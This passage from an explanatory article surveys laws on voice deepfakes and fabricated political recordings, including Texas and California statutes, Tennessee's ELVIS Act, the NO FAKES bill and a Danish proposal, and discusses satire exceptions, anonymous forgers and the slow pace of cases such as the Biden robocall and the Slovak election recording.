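| Measure | What it covers | Key date |
|---|---|---|
| Texas election law | Deceptive deepfake videos shortly before an election | Passed in 2019 |
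| California's AB 2839 | Deceptive election content, including audio | Judge ruled against it in August 2025 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness | In force since July 2024 |
| NO FAKES bill | A national right over digital copies of one's voice and likeness | Reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 |
| Danish copyright amendment | Realistic imitations of a person's voice, face or body | Government planned a start in March 2026 |

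A Texas law, as passed in 2019, makes it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. It doesn't mention audio-only recordings, so a forger could avoid it by posting only the audio of an invented call.

Traditional voice-likeness laws mostly stop companies from using a celebrity to sell things. A fake political leak doesn't usually sell anything, so its victim may have no claim under these laws. New York's law, for example, covers uses for advertising or trade. In July 2025 a federal judge let two voice actors continue parts of a lawsuit under New York law against Lovo, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports review. The actors said Lovo had cloned their voices and sold the clones under other names.

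Tennessee's law is broader because it also covers some tools, but only those whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The NO FAKES bill also targets products designed mainly to make unauthorised copies. A general speech model such as VibeVoice would probably fall outside both because it has many legitimate uses. A website that offered ready-made clones of politicians would be much more likely to be covered.

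The NO FAKES bill would also require platforms to remove unauthorised copies after a valid complaint. Victims of a fabricated conversation could find this more useful than the right to sue, because they wouldn't have to identify the maker first. But nobody can rely on the bill until Congress enacts it. The Danish proposal would also let people demand the removal of realistic imitations and seek compensation, with exceptions for parody and satire.

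None of these measures would do much about an invented podcast host, whose voice belongs to no one who could complain.

### Satire and political speech

A law that bans every fake political conversation would also ban a lot of legitimate comedy. People have long used impressions to mock politicians, and a satirical phone call works only if the voices are recognisable. American courts give political speech especially strong protection, which can cover false statements.

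In 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, used a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign advertisement. He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without that label. Kohls sued after California passed AB 2839. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law because it restricted too much protected speech. He at first left in place a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio-only content, then ruled against the law in August 2025.

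Exceptions for satire solve only part of the problem. If a law protects only obvious satire, a jury has to decide whether a reasonable listener would have recognized it, perhaps from a clip without its title. If the law protects anything its maker calls satire, a forger can call a forgery satire too. Crass made its tape of Thatcher and Reagan as political protest, but the newspapers treated it as evidence.

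A narrower law could require proof that someone knowingly presented an invented conversation as genuine to deceive people. It would leave most parody alone and would cover conversations faked by splicing or by impressionists as well as by AI. But prosecutors would find such cases harder to prove, especially against people who merely shared the file.

### Anonymity, borders and speed

A court can punish only a person it can identify and reach. Nobody has identified the maker of the Slovak recording. If that person was abroad, Slovak police would also have needed help from another country, which might have refused, particularly if its own government was involved. A victim can sue an unknown person and ask a court to make a platform reveal who registered the account that posted the recording, but the platform may have only a disposable email address.

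Even when investigators do find a suspect, the legal process is much slower than the recording:

| Case | Fake appeared | Legal action |
|---|---|---|
| Slovak election recording | September 2023 | Investigators never identified the maker |
| Biden robocall | January 2024 | Fine after eight months, acquittal after 17 |
| Maryland school principal | January 2024 | Arrest after three months, jail sentence in 2025 |
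| Kim Soo-hyun recording | May 2025 | Indictment after 13 months, trial still under way in November 2026 |

The Maryland case moved fastest, probably because the suspect worked at the same school as his target and left digital records. A local forger with a personal motive has more to fear from the law than a foreign group with no connection to the victim. Emergency court orders can be quicker than a trial, but they bind only the people and companies they name. A judge also has to decide whether the recording is fake before anyone has had time to examine it properly.

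Penalties may still discourage people with something to lose. A campaign consultant, an influencer or a company can't easily disappear after publishing a fake, and the fine against Kramer was 40,000 times what he paid for the audio. The size of the fine makes little difference to a forger who expects to stay anonymous.
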